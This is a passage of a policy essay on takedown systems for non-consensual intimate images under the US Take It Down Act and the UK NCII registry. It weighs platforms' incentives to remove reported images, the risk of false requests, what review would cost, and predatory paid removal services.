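People can misuse the power to have an image removed within 48 hours. A hostile person might falsely claim to be the woman in a lawful picture, or a politician might report an embarrassing satirical one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 20 other groups have objected to the American law, according to All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19*. Pfefferkorn points out that the law has no penalty for bad-faith requests and no right of appeal for the person whose picture is removed. She is particularly worried about sex workers and transgender people.

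The incentives favour removal. Suppose that a platform has reviewed a request and thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is valid. If the FTC punished every mistake, rejecting the request would carry an expected penalty of:

0.01 × $53,088 = $531

A platform that removes a lawful picture by mistake faces no penalty, because the Act protects good-faith removals. The risk of a fine is much lower while the FTC brings no cases, but a cautious platform would still remove the picture.

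One compromise is to hide a reported image at once and restore it if a reviewer finds that the report was false. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 are false, and its reviewers misjudge 5% of both genuine and false requests. Removing every reported image without review would permanently take down 1,000 lawful images. With review, 50 lawful images would stay hidden and 450 rightly reported images would reappear. Both the victim and the uploader therefore need a right of appeal, and a victim's appeal should hide the image again until a second reviewer decides. Platforms could also refuse automatic hiding to people who repeatedly send false requests.

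If each review took ten minutes and cost $5, 10,000 reviews would cost $50,000, slightly less than one maximum fine. A large company can afford that, but a small forum run by volunteers might struggle with even a few dozen requests. The forum could instead use a shared review service paid for by larger platforms.

The British Act requires ministers to designate a registry of NCII, and UKTN describes a "do not share" list that would let platforms block these images. If a lawful picture's fingerprint is added to that list by mistake, every participating platform may block the picture, so the registry needs a way to check entries and correct them quickly.

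The definition of an intimate image also limits what these systems remove. Pfefferkorn notes that pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie fall outside the American legal definition, which excludes many of the images Grok made. Extending the law to them would help victims but would also let people file takedown requests against ordinary holiday photos and fashion pictures. A platform can use a narrower rule in its own terms, such as removing a sexualised picture if someone has altered it and the person shown objects.

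Victims who get no help from platforms may pay for it. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, who found that adverts for paid services can push the free removal forms down the search results. In October, a court temporarily halted the operations of Digital Forensics, a company that the FTC (2026) accuses of misleading victims into believing it would identify their extorters and end the threats. Search engines could place the official forms and StopNCII above such adverts. This would cost them some advertising revenue but would not require them to judge any images.
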